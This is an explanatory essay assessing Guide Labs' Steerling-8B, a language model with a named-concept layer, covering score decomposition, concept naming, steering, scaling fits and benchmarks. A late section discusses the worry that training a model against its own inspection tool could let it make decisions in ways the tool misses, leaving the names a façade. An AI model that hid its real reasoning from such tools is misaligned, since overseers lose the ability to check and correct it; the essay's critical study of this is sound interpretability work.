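Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.2 trillion tokens, then on another 150 billion with more mathematics and code. To measure how much of a token's score comes from the concepts, they compute

(|k̂·W| + |û·W|) / (|k̂·W| + |û·W| + |ε·W|).

In the example, the known concepts contribute 3.6 − 0.4 = 3.2, so the result is (3.2 + 0.5)/(3.2 + 0.5 + 0.3) = 0.925. The average for Steerling-8B was 0.876.

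This figure includes the contributions of unknown concepts, so it is not the share that named concepts explain. A score would give 0.88 if known concepts contributed 7, unknown ones 1.8 and the residual 1.2, but also if they contributed 1, 7.8 and 1.2. The model's announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), likewise gives a combined figure of over 84%. The code repository, Guide Labs' *Steerling*, includes a notebook that divides each token's score into all three parts, so anyone with the model can measure the average share of the named concepts. Until that share is known, 0.876 is only an upper limit on how much of the output the library's names cover by this measure.

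A concept can also contribute a lot to a token's score without influencing which token the model chooses. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so a concept that adds 5 to every token's score does not change them. If the model answers a sum with "42" instead of "41", the concept "arithmetic" might have raised both scores equally, and something else must then determine the choice. Applying the same decomposition to the difference between the two scores can explain the choice, but the average of 0.876 does not measure this.

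Removing parts of the sum is a more direct test. Guide Labs reports in its announcement that deleting the residual from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. In the earlier experiment, models trained without a residual did worse. These results can both be true if a residual helps during training but matters less afterwards. The small effect of deletion is good evidence that the named and unknown concepts together provide most of what the model needs for these benchmarks. Testing the named concepts alone would require deleting the unknown ones too.

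### How well the names fit

The name-alignment score measures whether a concept's vector promotes words that fit the concept. Guide Labs multiplied the vector by the output weights, listed the tokens whose scores it raised most, and had Mistral-Small compare them with the concept's name and description. For "academic publishers", tokens such as "Wiley" and "ISBN" would count as relevant. A random sample of concepts averaged 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means that some tokens fit but many are off topic, and 4 means that most fit.

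Alignment measures only how a concept affects the output, so a vector could promote all the right words for football and still be active in texts about cookery. The concept loss measures how well the model predicts when concepts are active, and it was 0.002 for the finished model. However, the annotator gave each test chunk only about eight labels, so a model that ignored the text and assigned every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would also have a loss of roughly 0.002.

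The Guide Labs announcement gives a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts in new text. This means the model usually ranks texts with a given label above texts without it. The labels treated as correct in this test presumably came from the same annotator. If so, the model has learned to match the annotator's labels, including the wrong ones.

None of these measurements tests for leakage. The independence loss compares known concepts with unknown ones, and alignment covers only the strongest tokens. Finding out whether "football" also encodes, say, the players' nationality would require comparing its predicted activations with the true labels, as researchers have done for image networks.

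### Naming the unknown concepts

The unknown concepts have no labels to fix their positions in the list, so people have to name them afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names them from the tokens that each concept's vector promotes most. One unknown concept promotes British spellings, another promotes the word for "you" in six languages, and others promote typing errors and broken characters. These are useful finds because a library built from topics and tones would probably not include them.

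Most known concepts scored between 0.35 and 0.45 on a measure of coherence computed from the model's own vectors, while most unknown concepts scored between 0.20 and 0.30. A language model rated the two groups about equally crisp and useful after reading their top tokens and assigned names. The computed measure is better evidence of a difference in quality, because a fluent name can make loosely related tokens look like a crisp concept.

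### Steering the model

Guide Labs tested whether a person can make the model write about a chosen concept. The method adds the concept's vector to the hidden state in several of the transformer's upper layers, rather than changing an activation inside the module. The effect passes through layers that have no named dimensions, so nobody can calculate it in advance from the exact sum.

Mistral-Small rated the resulting texts from 0 to 2, both for how clearly they expressed the concept and for how well they were written. The table gives averages for 72 random concepts. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either rating is low.

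| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| After main run, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| After main run, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After main run, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After second phase, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but it made the writing worse. After the main run, roughly a third of concepts never became active at any steering strength, a problem that Guide Labs associates with rarer concepts. The second phase therefore included training on steering. One additional loss rewarded increases in the concept's activation when its vector was added, and another rewarded the model for producing the concept's characteristic words. The better scores afterwards partly reflect this training, but steering still only matched the earlier result for a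 plain prompt.

Subtracting a concept's vector to suppress the concept can also raise the scores of unrelated tokens. When Guide Labs subtracted the vector for "academic and commercial publishing", the scores of tokens such as "breakpoints" rose, because the vector had been lowering them. The final method lowers the scores of only the tokens that the concept promotes, and also pushes the hidden state away from the concept.

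Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) applied such controls to prompts about weapons, self-harm and manipulation. Harmful answers fell from 80% to 29%, a larger improvement than another 8-billion-parameter model achieved after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples. One of the two techniques copies the whole pattern of activations from the sentence "I cannot help with that" and imposes it on the answer. This shows that the activations control the output, but it doesn't test whether the names are correct, because the technique would work equally well if every concept had the wrong name. The experiment also doesn't show how the controls affect harmless requests.

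### Accuracy and scale

To test whether the module makes a language model worse, and whether any harm grows with model size, Guide Labs trained next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the module. The backbones, which are the transformers without the module, ranged from about 10 million to 5 billion parameters. The library is the same size in every model, so the module's share of the parameters falls from 89% with the smallest backbone to 4% in Steerling-8B.

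They fitted the loss of each family to

L(P, D) = L∞ + A/P^α + B/D^β,

where P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The table shows this limit with its 90% interval. It also gives the percentage by which ten times more compute reduces the loss, calculated from a separate fit. Losses of next-token and diffusion models are not comparable with each other.

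| Family | Loss limit | 90% interval | Reduction per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 1.86 | 1.52 to 1.93 | 12.9% |
| Next-token, with module | 1.19 | 0.49 to 1.59 | 14.9% |
| Diffusion | 2.66 | 1.95 to 2.84 | 11.5% |
| Diffusion, with module | 1.94 | 0.14 to 2.47 | 15.3% |

Guide Labs concludes that the module raises the loss by a small, fixed amount. The fits do not suggest that this gap grows with model size and, taken literally, imply that models with the module would eventually do better than those without it, which is hard to believe. More likely, the huge library handicaps the smallest models, so the loss falls faster as models grow. Guide Labs gives the same explanation for the steeper slopes. The intervals are too wide to settle the matter. For the diffusion family with the module, the limit could lie almost anywhere between 0.1 and 2.5.

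Guide Labs describes the study as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets used for the fits run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. Steerling-8B used about 250 times the largest of these budgets. Its loss was 2.72, close to the 2.61 predicted from the small models, so the formula extrapolates fairly well. But there is no 8-billion-parameter model without the module to compare it with, so the module's effect on loss at that size remains unmeasured. Ismail and colleagues had earlier found that, at three smaller sizes, average benchmark accuracy was almost the same with and without the module.

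The study also found that larger budgets improved the concept measurements. Alignment depended mostly on the amount of text, while the separation of known from unknown concepts depended mostly on model size. Predictions for the 8B model were close for alignment (3.87 predicted, 3.77 actual) and for the concepts' contribution (0.915 predicted, 0.876 actual). Its independence loss, where lower is better, was 1.55, which is better than the 2.16 predicted by one fit but worse than the 0.62 predicted by another.

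Comparisons with other models are less informative about the module, because the training data, compute and design all differ. The table gives average benchmark scores in per cent, over seven tests for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
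| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The six other models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. As a base model, Steerling-8B scored about 11% (6 percentage points) below their average. After instruction tuning, the gap was about 26% (12 points). The module could account for some of the gap, but the comparison can't separate its effect from that of using less training compute. The other models all date from 2023 to early 2025, so the results don't show how the design would compare with current models.

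### Whether the names could be a façade

A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* objected that a model trained to match labelled concepts might only appear interpretable, while the concepts have no effect on its decisions. It called the method an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model to score well on the same tool that people use to inspect it. Such training can lead the model to make its decisions in ways the tool doesn't detect.

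The exact decomposition answers part of this objection. Unlike a concept that a probe detects, an active concept in Steerling-8B always adds a known amount to the score of every token that its vector affects. Of the five conditions on a name, the concepts therefore meet nativeness, and they meet agreement for edits inside the module.

A model's reasons may still be hidden even when its concepts are named. An activation with exactly the stated effect can still leak unrelated information, and unknown concepts could determine the output while the named ones contribute to every score without changing the result. Measuring leakage, and separately measuring the share contributed by known concepts, would address both possibilities.

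Even perfect names would describe only one layer, at the end of the model. The module receives the hidden state after 32 transformer layers have done nearly all the computation, and none of their dimensions has an assigned name. The module can show that "football" raised the score for "goal", but not how the transformer detected that the text was about football.

Ismail and colleagues trace a concept back to the prompt with integrated gradients, using the vector for a hidden token as the baseline. Both this vector and the word's own vector occur in training, but the blends between them that the method uses do not, so this step is less exact than the final sum.

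The system can also link a piece of Steerling-8B's output to its training data by searching the 11 billion labelled chunks for those closest in meaning. Guide Labs says these matches don't show which texts caused the output.

### Other language models with concept layers

Smaller models have used related designs. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), Sun and colleagues got concepts from ChatGPT for tasks such as judging reviews and sorting news into world, sport, business and technology. A complete list of concepts is more realistic for a narrow task, but such a list is of little use for general writing. Models that generate protein sequences have also used concept layers.

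Other designs don't name their components in advance but keep a simple path from them to the output. Backpack language models (Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) give each token several unnamed "sense vectors", which people can inspect after training. PRISM (Ley and colleagues, 2026) builds each prediction from a few learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. People can look at those examples to see what a prototype represents and then name it.
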